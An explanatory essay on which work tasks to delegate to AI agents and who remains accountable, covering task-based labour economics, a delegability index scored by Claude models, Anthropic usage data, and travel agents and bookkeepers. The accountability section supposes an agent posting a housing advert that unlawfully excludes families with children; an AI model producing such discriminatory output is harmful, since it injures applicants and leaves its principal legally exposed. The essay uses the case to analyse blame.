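# Which tasks to delegate to AI agents, and who stays responsible for the result

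## Jobs, tasks and responsibility: the argument and its terms

Delegating work to an AI agent means giving software a goal, and the access it needs, and letting it carry out a piece of a person's job. That raises two practical questions: which pieces to hand over, and who answers when the result is wrong. Both are easier to discuss with an ordinary job in view. A property manager looks after a building on behalf of its owner, and in a normal month she will:

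- advertise vacant flats
- show them to prospective tenants
- collect the rent
- inspect the building and its equipment
- arrange repairs
- pay the insurance, tax and maintenance bills
- settle complaints
- prepare the budget and the financial reports

The list condenses the one in *Property, Real Estate, and Community Association Managers*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. Each item is a task, meaning a unit of work with its own result, such as a bill paid or a flat let. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) distinguishes tasks from skills, which are a worker's capabilities for performing them. One of the eleven entries in the bureau's full list is that managers must comply with anti-discrimination law when they advertise or lease. This is a condition on how managers do their other work rather than a task with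 its own result, and somebody has to answer for it if a manager breaks it.

A bundle is the set of tasks that one worker is hired to do together. The economists Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks." Their example is a plumber, who diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains things to customers as well as fixing pipes.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers and code. A chatbot can draft a reply to a tenant with a leaking tap, but an agent with access to the property manager's email, calendar and contractor list can read the complaint, ask two plumbers for a price, book one and tell the tenant when to be home. Older property software could also route a repair request, but only through steps a programmer had set in advance. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026)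 points out that agents have more discretion over how to do a task because they work from vague natural-language instructions.

The remaining terms describe what AI can do to a single task, such as collecting rent. Every month the manager matches the payments in the bank account against the tenants' ledger and chases whoever has not paid. Exposure is how far AI could speed up or perform that task, regardless of who ends up doing it. Augmentation means that a person does the task with AI help and produces the result, as when the manager matches the payments herself while a model suggests which payment belongs to which flat. Automation means that software does the task with little or no human involvement, as when it matches the payments and sends the reminders. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, make much the same distinction between an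 agent that supports a worker and one that performs the task without her.

Delegating a task means handing it to an agent to carry out, along with the authority the agent needs to act. Here that authority would be a login to the bank account and permission to write to tenants in the manager's name. She can delegate most of the task and still approve each reminder before it goes out. Delegation is not unique to AI. The bureau's list already describes managers who "delegate bill payment", and the job exists because owners who lack the time or expertise to run a building hire someone else to do it.

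A task's exposure can differ from its delegability, which is how much of the task an agent could carry out from a stated goal, whether or not anyone lets it. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), which scored thousands of tasks for delegability, gives bank reconciliation as an example. A model that could only talk saved little time on it, while an agent with access to both the bank statement and the ledger can finish the job. The paper describes delegation as a change of the task's owner, which is a little loose. The executor changes, but it is disputed whether ownership in any fuller sense changes too.

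### The task approach in economics

Economists were analysing work as a series of tasks long before there were AI agents. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked which tasks a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They classed record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service at a bank counter as routine, and medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people, cleaning and truck driving as nonroutine. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. Most adults can read the handwriting on a cheque, but Autor and colleagues classed that as nonroutine because no one could spell out how to do it.

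Their model fits on one line:

Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> × L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, L<sub>R</sub> routine labour, L<sub>N</sub> nonroutine labour and C computer capital. The plus sign means that computers and routine workers are interchangeable, so the wage for routine work falls as computers get cheaper. The multiplication means that more routine input makes nonroutine work more productive. If β is one half, for instance, a fourfold increase in routine input doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds to output. In a property office, cheaper rent-matching would lower the pay for matching rents and raise the value of an hour spent settling a dispute, as long as neither kind of work can fully replace the other.

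This did not require computers to do everything a worker did. The cash machine, an example from Autor and colleagues, took over many of a bank teller's functions, though it could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Their model explains 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the explained shift came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

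The boundary they drew has since moved. Driving through city traffic was one of their examples of a task beyond programmed rules, and driverless taxis now do it in San Francisco. Autor and Thompson explain that modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules first. Employers can therefore no longer use the distinction between routine and nonroutine work to tell which tasks a machine can take, but looking at tasks rather than job titles is still useful.

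The 2003 model does not account for tasks that did not exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) add them in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their framework, automation has a displacement effect, in which capital takes over tasks that people used to do. This always reduces labour's share of the value produced. New tasks have a reinstatement effect, which raises labour's share and the demand for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before their article to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. For the property manager, a new task that no owner paid for in 2003 might be setting the agent's spending limit or reading what it sent to tenants overnight.

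### Four claims

The argument about AI agents builds on this work. Agents take over tasks from the bundle, it runs, while a person remains answerable for the outcome. That is really four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Jobs are bundles of tasks.
2. Agents take over some of those tasks sooner than others.
3. Losing a task does not by itself end a job.
4. People can hand over the execution of a task, but not the accountability for it.

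The claim that jobs are bundles of tasks can be tested, because it assumes that the tasks can be separated and that we can learn something from each on its own. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, thinks tasks are the right place to start but warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed items. One reader of his essay went further, objecting that the boundaries between tasks come from how work is organised and not from the activity itself. The property manager's work gives this objection some support. She learns which tenant is in trouble while collecting the rent, and uses that knowledge when the same tenant complains about the neighbours. If an AI agent collects the rent instead, she may lose that knowledge. Such losses are the unbundling cost, and jobs range from weak bundles, whose tasks can be separated with little loss, to strong bundles,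 whose tasks cannot. If nearly every job were a strong bundle, or if scores for separate tasks predicted what happens to jobs no better than job titles do, calling a job a bundle would tell us very little.

Agents will probably take over some tasks before others, partly because they have no bodies and cannot inspect a boiler room, and partly because law or a licence requires a human to perform or sign for certain things. The harm a mistake could do matters too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes among the properties of a task how hard it is to verify the outcome and whether the effects are reversible. The manager can throw away a bad draft of an email but cannot take it back once it is sent. Evidence against this claim would be employers handing over whole jobs at once, or agents becoming competent at all the tasks in a job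 at about the same time. Gans gives a reason to take the first possibility seriously. Automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so firms may adopt a package of tools at once. For example, if an agent already reads the repair requests and pays the plumbers, it may make sense to have it keep the accounts as well.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered a hopeful version of the claim about lost tasks in May 2026, when he remarked that if 90 percent of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10 percent. Gans asks when that would be true. It is likeliest when the leftover tasks are the ones that limit the quality of the whole service, so that a manager freed from paperwork handles disputes better, and when a cheaper or better service brings in new customers. The arithmetic is demanding. A manager who needs a tenth of her former hours for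 each building can look after ten times as many buildings. Unless the number of buildings grows or the remaining work expands to fill her day, nine managers in ten have nothing to do. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects nothing so drastic. It projects 4 percent more of these jobs between 2024 and 2034, and notes that automating tasks such as posting vacancies may slow the growth.)

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks software takes over. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that looked set to disappear 40 years ago. Software took the simpler tasks from accounting clerks, whose wages rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. It took the more complex tasks from inventory clerks, whose wages fell by 13 percent while their numbers grew by 175 percent. Both occupations survived, as the claim requires, but the claim is modest because it allows an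 occupation to lose a third of its jobs.

A real counterexample would be a job that disappeared after machines took over one of its tasks, even though customers still wanted the service and the other tasks still needed a person. Autor and Thompson also describe a future in which cheaper and more capable machines make human expertise economically worthless. The claim would then be irrelevant, because jobs would lose all their tasks rather than just some of them.

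### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The claim about accountability needs more care because "responsible" has several meanings. Suppose the property manager tells an agent to fill an empty flat quickly. The agent writes and posts an advertisement that describes the flat as ideal for a couple without children. US housing law generally forbids advertisements that state such a preference. A mother of two sees the advertisement and complains.

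Causal responsibility concerns who or what caused this, and here there were several causes. The agent wrote the sentence, the manager set the goal and did not read the draft, and the company that built the agent sold it without a check for unlawful wording.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify his or her conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. In most US states a property manager needs a licence, so this manager answers to at least two forums: the owner, who can end her contract, and the licensing board.

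Liability is accountability that a court can enforce, usually by making someone pay. It may fall on a party who did nothing, such as the building's owner, who never saw the advertisement.

Moral blame requires more than a causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and weigh the possible consequences, and the freedom to choose. The manager meets all three, since she could have read the draft. The agent meets the first, but philosophers disagree about whether any computer could meet the other two. Researchers who study how people assign fault also separate some of these questions. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors judged causal contribution and intention separately for the victim, the user and the deployer of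 an AI system. The survey grouped the AI system with its deployer.

Tomašev and colleagues seem to think accountability can move to the agent, since their definition of intelligent delegation includes a transfer of accountability along with authority and responsibility. Ordinary delegation suggests a way to reconcile this with the claim that whoever delegates stays accountable. When an owner hires a manager, the manager becomes accountable to the owner, but the owner remains accountable to the tenants. Similarly, an agent might be accountable to the manager in a limited sense, by keeping a log of its actions and losing its access after an error, but the manager would still have to answer to the licensing board.

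In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley rejects the idea that machines escape accountability, which often circulates as a line from an old IBM presentation. He argues that companies can watch everything a computer does and reprogram it after one mistake, but may not treat an employee that way. This seems largely right as a point about control. But one of his examples is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat, and part of his case is that the public can easily identify the company and complain to it. In that example the company answers for the car, much as we would expect from the idea he rejects.

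Two kinds of evidence would count against the claim. One would be a legal system that held agents responsible for their own actions and gave them their own duties and assets. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible future in which society treats an agent first as an artifact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold either the AI or an associated entity accountable, to deal with agents that keep running after their owner has died or whose controllers hide behind shell companies.

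Accountability could also disappear, leaving what philosophers call a responsibility gap. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four ways in which computers make this more likely, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restate them: so many people contribute that no one stands out, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and firms own systems without being liable for them. The radiation machine Therac-25 is the classic case of many contributors. It massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

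If a property manager can say "the agent did it" and face no further questions, she is no longer accountable, and neither is the agent. If owners, licensing boards and courts came to accept that answer, the claim that people stay responsible for work they delegate to agents would be false in practice, however well its terms were defined.

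## Scoring 18,796 work tasks for delegation to agents

Most researchers who study which tasks agents could take over start from the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into short statements of what people do. One of the statements for electricians is "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components." The February 2026 release has 18,796 statements for 923 occupations, about 20 each. People who do the jobs also rate how important each task is and how often they do it.

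The task statements vary a lot in how much work they cover. One of the travel agent's tasks is collecting payment, and another is "Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages", which most people would call four tasks. The more work a statement covers, the more likely it is that some part needs a person.

In October 2026 Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published the Agent Delegability Index, for which two AI models rated each of these statements on how much of the task an agent could carry out. The ratings are the most direct evidence so far on whether agents will take over some tasks before others, but no agent attempted any of the tasks.

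### From whole occupations to tasks

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known early estimate of this sort in *The Future of Employment* (2017). They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical classifier on those labels, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. They concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. Because they scored whole occupations, every bookkeeper got the same probability, including those who spend half the week talking to clients.

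Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to rating whole occupations. They used survey answers about what individual workers did, and the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 percent across 21 countries. It fell because most people in the occupations previously rated high-risk also did things that were hard to automate.

Later measures focused on particular technologies. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) wrote a rubric for scoring how well a task suits machine learning, and found few if any occupations in which every task suited it. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked ten applications of AI to the 52 human abilities that O*NET lists, and scored each occupation by the abilities it needs.

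In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed to language models if a model, alone or with software built on top of it, could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 scored the tasks. In one common version of the score, a task gets 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if it needs the extra software and 0 otherwise.

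That is a test of exposure. An employer deciding whether to hand a task over needs a test of delegability.

### Four levels and four barriers

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño fixed the technology as the agents that anyone could use in October 2026. Each task then belongs at one of four levels:

- **No meaningful role:** an agent cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- **Augmentation:** a person does the task, with AI help at each step.
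- **Partial delegation:** an agent can carry out substantial steps from a stated goal, but a person still has to do at least one essential step, or review and correct the work before anyone uses it.
- **Full delegation:** given only the goal and access, an agent can finish the whole task to a standard that a competent worker would accept. The person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

The top two levels differ in whether a person has to check the agent's work. The property manager has delegated rent reminders fully if she can accept them as the agent wrote them, and only in part if she has to read through them and fix some. The raters disagree most about this distinction, which is hard to draw from a one-line description of a task.

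The raters gave each task a level and also flagged any of four barriers that applied. A physical barrier means the task needs someone to be there or to handle something. An accountability barrier means that law, a licence or professional liability requires a person to do the task or sign for it. A trust barrier means the task depends on in-person care, persuasion or trust. An access barrier means the task depends on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach.

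The paper is somewhat inconsistent about how accountability affects the levels. Under the rubric, raters judge what is technically feasible and ignore what the law allows, because the flag records that separately. But according to the paper, the need for a professional's signature keeps a task at augmentation or partial delegation. The models had only the rubric, so some of the work they placed at full delegation may still need a human to sign for it.

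### How the score works

Two Anthropic models rated the tasks: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and, as the secondary rater, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each prompt contained one task, the name of the occupation and the rubric. Each model returned a level, the barriers, the percentage of the task's working time that an agent could take over, and the number of minutes a competent person would need. The final level is the lower of the two models' levels, and the final time percentage is the average of their two percentages.

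An occupation's score is a weighted share of its tasks:

weight of a task = (importance × frequency) ÷ (the sum of importance × frequency over all the occupation's tasks)

score = the sum of the weights of all tasks at partial or full delegation

Importance runs from 1 to 5, frequency from 1 (yearly or less) to 7 (hourly or more), and the delegation level from 0 (no meaningful role for an agent) to 3 (full delegation). In an invented example, a lettings assistant works for the property manager and has five tasks.

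| Task | Importance | Frequency | Weight | Sonnet | Haiku | Level used | Time an agent could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tenants' emails | 4 | 6 | 24% | 2 | 3 | 2 | 65% |
| Match rents to the ledger | 4 | 5 | 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| Show flats | 5 | 5 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Inspect empty flats | 4 | 4 | 16% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Handle complaints about neighbours | 3 | 5 | 15% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 40% |

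The products of importance and frequency happen to add up to 100, so each product is also the weight in percent. Emails and rents reach at least partial delegation, which gives a score of 24 + 20 = 44 percent. Only rents reach full delegation, so the stricter score is 20 percent. Multiplying each weight by the value in the last column and adding the results gives a time-based score of 15.6 + 18 + 0 + 1.6 + 6 = 41.2 percent.

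Haiku's ratings alone would have put this assistant at 59 percent, because they also placed the complaints at partial delegation. The weights also don't measure hours worked. A task done every hour counts at most seven times as much as an equally important task done once a year, although an office worker would do it about two thousand times as often.

### What the models found

The models rated 25.9 percent of the O*NET statements as offering agents no meaningful role, 24.1 percent as suited to augmentation, 47.6 percent to partial delegation and 2.4 percent to full delegation. By these ratings, agents can do a good part of the work in half the tasks but can complete almost none of the tasks alone.

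To cover workers worldwide, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño matched the American task statements to 433 occupational groups in the international classification of jobs, then weighted the groups by employment in 146 countries with 2.3 billion workers. The world score is 35.2 percent for partial delegation or above and 2.5 percent for full delegation. The first figure is well below half because so many people work on farms, on building sites and in workshops.

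| Occupational group | Score (partial or full delegation) | Share of task weight with each barrier, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | access 74.0%, trust 51.6%, accountability 35.5% |
| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | trust 18.0%, accountability 10.8% |
| Professionals | 69.9% | access 64.2%, trust 50.2%, accountability 44.8% |
| Technicians | 64.4% | accountability 40.0% |
| Service and sales workers | 39.6% | physical 72.2%, trust 43.8% |
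| Machine operators | 18.4% | physical 86.0% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 17.4% | physical 90.3% |
| Craft workers | 17.4% | physical 88.2% |
| Elementary occupations | 12.3% | physical 94.1% |

Managers have the highest score, but very little of their work could be fully delegated. Clerks are the group whose work does reach that level. Coding and proof-reading clerks rank highest for full delegation, at 67.7 percent of their weighted tasks. Payroll clerks score 100 percent because an agent could do a substantial part of every payroll task, but their figure for full delegation is only 16.1 percent.

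The barriers explain much of this pattern. Manual work scores low because agents can't do physical tasks. Access is the most common barrier in all four office groups, and it seems the easiest for an employer to remove because part of it only requires issuing a login. A login doesn't remove the accountability barrier, which applies to nearly half of professional work but only about a tenth of clerical work. A task can have several barriers, so the percentages overlap.

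Singapore scores 64.2 percent, the United States 51.9 percent, India 27.8 percent and Burundi 14.7 percent. In the paper's regression, a country with twice the income per head scores about five points higher. This difference comes almost entirely from the mix of jobs, because every country gets the same score for the same occupation. A clerk in Burundi who keeps paper files therefore gets the same score as one in Singapore whose files are all on a server. The farm figures are even less reliable, because they use just 193 American task statements to represent the work of skilled farmers, foresters and fishers everywhere.

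Full delegation was likeliest for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. The authors fitted a curve in which the log-odds of full delegation depend on x, the natural logarithm of the minutes:

log-odds = constant + 0.87x − 0.18x²

The curve peaks where x = 0.87 ÷ (2 × 0.18), or about 2.4, which is 11 minutes with these rounded coefficients and 11.8 with the exact ones. Their explanation is that very short tasks are often part of a physical or social activity, while long ones usually contain a judgement or a sign-off, and one human step is enough to keep the whole task at partial delegation. This is plausible, and it means the 12 minutes should not be read as a limit on how long an agent can work. The rubric assumes agents that can manage jobs of several hours. But nobody timed the tasks, and the minutes are guesses that the models generated in the same reply as the level, so the curve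 only shows how those guesses relate to the levels the models assigned.

The ranking of occupations differs little from earlier ones, which is perhaps the most awkward result. Before collecting the ratings, the authors registered a prediction that their scores would correlate at between 0.40 and 0.80 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and of Felten and colleagues. Anything higher, they wrote, would mean that the index added little beyond exposure. The correlations were 0.93 and 0.89. Exposure and delegability can differ on a single task such as bank reconciliation, but the occupations that an agent could take over are mostly the ones that a chatbot could already speed up. The index's contribution is to show the gap between partial and full delegation, and the reasons for it.

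### How far to trust the scores

The choice of model affects the world score more than any choice of weights. The score is 35.3 percent using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4 percent using Haiku's alone. The published figure of 35.2 percent is close to Sonnet's because it uses the lower of the two ratings for each task, and Haiku usually rates higher. Using the higher rating instead would have given at least 51.4 percent.

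Sonnet and Haiku gave different levels for about a third of all tasks because they apply different standards, not because of random noise. On a second run of 100 tasks, Sonnet gave the same level 95 percent of the time and Haiku 87 percent.

The wording of the instruction given to the models also affects the scores. The main ratings used a neutral instruction. Re-rating 1,500 tasks with the software's default instruction, which describes the model as a coding agent with tools, raised Sonnet's share of tasks at partial delegation or above from 37.6 to 56.8 percent but barely changed Haiku's. Sonnet agreed better with human ratings under the neutral instruction, with a kappa of 0.85 compared with 0.61 under the default. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

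The human ratings also have problems. The registered plan called for three people to rate 1,500 tasks each. Because of time and cost, Jiménez Londoño, one of the two authors, instead led a group of student raters through 300 tasks. They did not see the models' ratings, which is good, but they did not record who rated what, so we cannot tell how much the raters disagreed with one another.

The human raters chose the same level as the models on 71 percent of the 300 tasks and otherwise favored more delegation. They put 50 tasks at full delegation, and the models put 42 of those at partial delegation. So people and models largely agreed that an agent could do the work, but disagreed about whether someone would then have to check it. Given this evidence, it would not be safe to assume that only 2.4 percent of tasks can go to an agent without review.

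 The 2.4 percent figure is therefore much less secure than the finding that half the tasks reach partial delegation.

As a further check, a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated 1,500 tasks with the help of web searches. Its ratings agreed closely with those of the other two (a kappa of 0.87), but it comes from the same company, so the agreement may partly reflect shared blind spots.

The paper calls its headline figure of 35.2 percent a share of "task time", but the formula adds up task weights, and it counts a task's whole weight even if an agent could do only part of it. The version that uses the models' time estimates gives 29.5 percent, but it still weights tasks by importance and frequency, not by the hours people spend on them.

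The ranking of occupations is more reliable than the percentages. When a European list of 8,229 skills replaced the O*NET tasks, the new scores for occupational groups had a correlation of 0.88 with Sonnet's original scores. An employer could reasonably use the index to decide where to look first, but not how many people to hire.

### What people already hand over

The index describes what agents could do. The largest public record of what people actually do with AI is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude match each one to an O*NET task. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025, and Anthropic notes that most involved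 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the models that rated the tasks.

By then, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent in earlier work. In the March edition, which used data from February, Anthropic (2026) found that the figure had barely moved. The figure shows that somebody has tried Claude on those tasks, not that Claude is now used for a quarter of the work in half of all jobs. The count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and in the January analysis a task qualified with as few as 15 conversations out of a million.

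A separate Anthropic study compared possible use with actual use. Language models could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, by Eloundou and colleagues' measure. Observed use covered 33 percent, with automated uses counted in full and augmentation counted as half. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage. Some of the gap comes from legal limits, missing software and the need for someone to verify the output. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

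Success rates are another reason for caution. In the November data, Claude succeeded at 67 percent of chat tasks but only 49 percent of API tasks. The API rate fell from around 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can correct the model as they go, which would be a reason to involve a person during a task and not just at the end. The comparison is rough because Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, users choose which tasks to bring, and each API record is a single request and reply that may come from the middle of a longer job.

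Anthropic also sorts conversations into automation and augmentation, which here includes asking Claude for explanations or feedback. In chat, augmentation led by 56 to 41 percent in January 2025, fell behind in August and led again by 52 to 45 percent in November. About three-quarters of API use was automation. In March, Anthropic reported that augmentation had risen slightly in chat and that automation had fallen sharply in the API. A change in the sample may partly explain this, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had come to make up a large share of API traffic and splits one job into many small requests.

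Experience does not seem to make people delegate more, either. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task with Claude and less likely to delegate it outright. Their success rate was also about 3 to 5 percentage points higher, depending on what Anthropic controlled for. Perhaps people learn where they need to step in, or those who never got good results had already stopped using Claude.

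The June edition gives no new overall split, but it shows how much delegation depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork, another of its products, on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. For example, a typical session that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

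In the same edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. More than a third expected AI to be capable of most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share AI can do today about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, and often said it lacks judgement and context. The respondents were regular Claude users, and 30 percent had computer or mathematical jobs, so they are not typical of workers in general. The usage records show what people asked for and what Claude produced, but not whether anyone checked the result before using it or who took the blame if it was wrong.

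### When a job is mostly one task

Counting tasks treats them all as similar in size, which is wrong for many jobs. Claude usage covered only two of the nine tasks O*NET lists for data entry workers, but one of those, reading documents and typing in their contents, is most of the job. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes up most of their time. Anthropic therefore calculated what share of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully, weighting each task by how long it takes, how often it is done and how often Claude succeeds at it. On this measure, data entry workers moved close to the top of the ranking and microbiologists moved down.

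Economists disagree about how such concentration affects employment, which is one reason a high score does not by itself predict job losses. In Anthropic's summary, Hampole and colleagues (2025) argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can then move their time to the others. Gans and Avi Goldfarb model jobs in which the tasks depend on one another so closely that employment may not change until AI has reached all of them.

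The economic gains also depend heavily on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Anthropic estimated that, at an elasticity of 1, current uses of Claude would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. At 0.5, where the tasks that AI does not speed up hold back the rest, the estimated gain was 0.7 to 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 after also allowing for failed tasks.

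The property manager is one of Anthropic's examples. Claude users already use it for the job's record-keeping and for comparing rents with the market. The remaining tasks are securing loans, negotiating with architects and meeting the board, which require more education on average. Anthropic counts this as a gain in skill, and it may be one. But the calculation leaves out any unbundling cost, which can't be estimated from scores for separate tasks.

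## Travel agents, bookkeepers and accountants: when a task can be split from a job

Booking flights was a large part of a travel agent's job until websites let travellers do it themselves. Those websites were much simpler than AI agents, but they took one task out of a job and left the rest to people. What then happened to travel agents gives some idea of when an unbundling cost matters.

In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano uses the history of travel agents to argue that firms buy bundles of tasks, not isolated ones. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the work, so travel agents lost those tasks. The agents who stayed moved upmarket, charging planning fees and joining luxury consortia that offer upgrades. Garicano cites Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics, who found that travel agent employment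 is more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* page lists 61,500 travel agents in 2025. An archived edition of *Travel Agents* gives 82,800 for 2010, so employment has fallen by about a quarter since then. If Tedeschi counted the same people, the peak was above 154,000, and most of the loss came before 2010. In May 2021, during the pandemic, the bureau counted only 37,190, but that figure leaves out the self-employed, who are about an eighth of the occupation.

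The official pay figures broadly fit Garicano's. The median travel agent earned $50,160 in 2025, which was 98 percent of the median for all occupations and 57 percent more than in 2010. The median for bookkeeping clerks rose by 49 percent over the same period. But Garicano's figures cover everyone who works at a travel agency, including people who never deal with a traveller. They are also weekly, so they do not establish his claim that the remaining agents earn more per hour.

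He also compares accountants with the clerks who keep the books. Frey and Osborne put the probability that computers could take over accounting and auditing at 94 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics nevertheless projects growth for accountants (*Accountants and Auditors*) and decline for the clerks (*Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*).

| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay, 2025 | Projected change in jobs |
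|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | 61,500 (2025) | $50,160 | 0%, 2025–35 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 (2025) | $50,670 | −6%, 2025–35 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 (2024) | $83,680 | +5%, 2024–34 |

Garicano explains this by calling the clerk's work a weak bundle and the accountant's a strong one. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that a bank will rely on, and bears the legal risk. The bureau's descriptions give this some support. An auditing clerk who finds a small error may correct it, but typically reports a major discrepancy to accountants or other senior staff. Larger companies already give some clerks a single task, such as paying suppliers. If firms can divide a job this finely between people, they can probably hand part of it to software without losing much.

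The bureau gives different reasons for its projections, though. It expects automation to push both occupations towards analysis and advice, and it projects growth for accountants because of globalisation, a growing economy and complicated tax rules. So the gap between the two projections may have as much to do with demand as with how easily each job's tasks can be separated. Many accountants also have no audit to sign. Publicly traded companies need a licensed accountant to sign what they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but management accountants prepare figures for use inside a company.

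Projections are weak evidence in any case. In 2006 the bureau expected the number of bookkeeping clerks to grow from 2,114,000 to 2,377,000 by 2016, and in 2010 it expected 14 percent growth by 2020, but there are now 28 percent fewer clerks than in 2006. The bureau also wrongly expected the number of travel agents to rise by 10 percent between 2010 and 2020. Its current method assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau warns that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The decline in clerks is therefore better evidence for Garicano's view than either projection.

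### When splitting a job pays

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can help a worker with one task while she still does both, or it can do that task alone while she does only the other. The choice depends on the unbundling cost.

In an invented example, a travel agent who is paid $30 an hour spends one hour booking a holiday and one hour advising the client. With AI assistance that costs $1, she can do the booking in half an hour. An AI system could do the booking alone for $2, but then information gets lost between the two tasks. For example, the client tells the travel agent about her bad knee, but the AI doesn't get this information and books a hotel without a lift. The unbundling cost is the average cost of such mistakes.

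| Arrangement | Person's hours | Pay | AI | Unbundling cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does both tasks alone | 2 | $60 | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| AI assists with booking | 1.5 | $45 | $1 | $0 | $46 |
| AI books alone, weak bundle | 1 | $30 | $2 | $3 | $35 |
| AI books alone, strong bundle | 1 | $30 | $2 | $25 | $57 |

Inside the job, the booking costs $16, which is half an hour's pay plus the software. The agency should split the job if

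unbundling cost < cost of the task inside the job − cost of the AI doing it alone

which here means less than $16 − $2 = $14. At $3 the agency splits the job, and at $25 it keeps the job whole and gives the agent an AI assistant.

The effect on employment also depends on how many more holidays people buy when the price falls. Suppose the agency sells 1,000 a week at cost, which takes 50 people working 40 hours each, and that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about half a percent. If the agency splits the job, the price falls to $35 and sales rise to about 1,310, but each holiday takes only one hour of a person's time, so the agency needs 33 people. To keep all 50, it would have to sell 2,000 holidays a week, which would require demand to be more than two and a half times as responsive to price.

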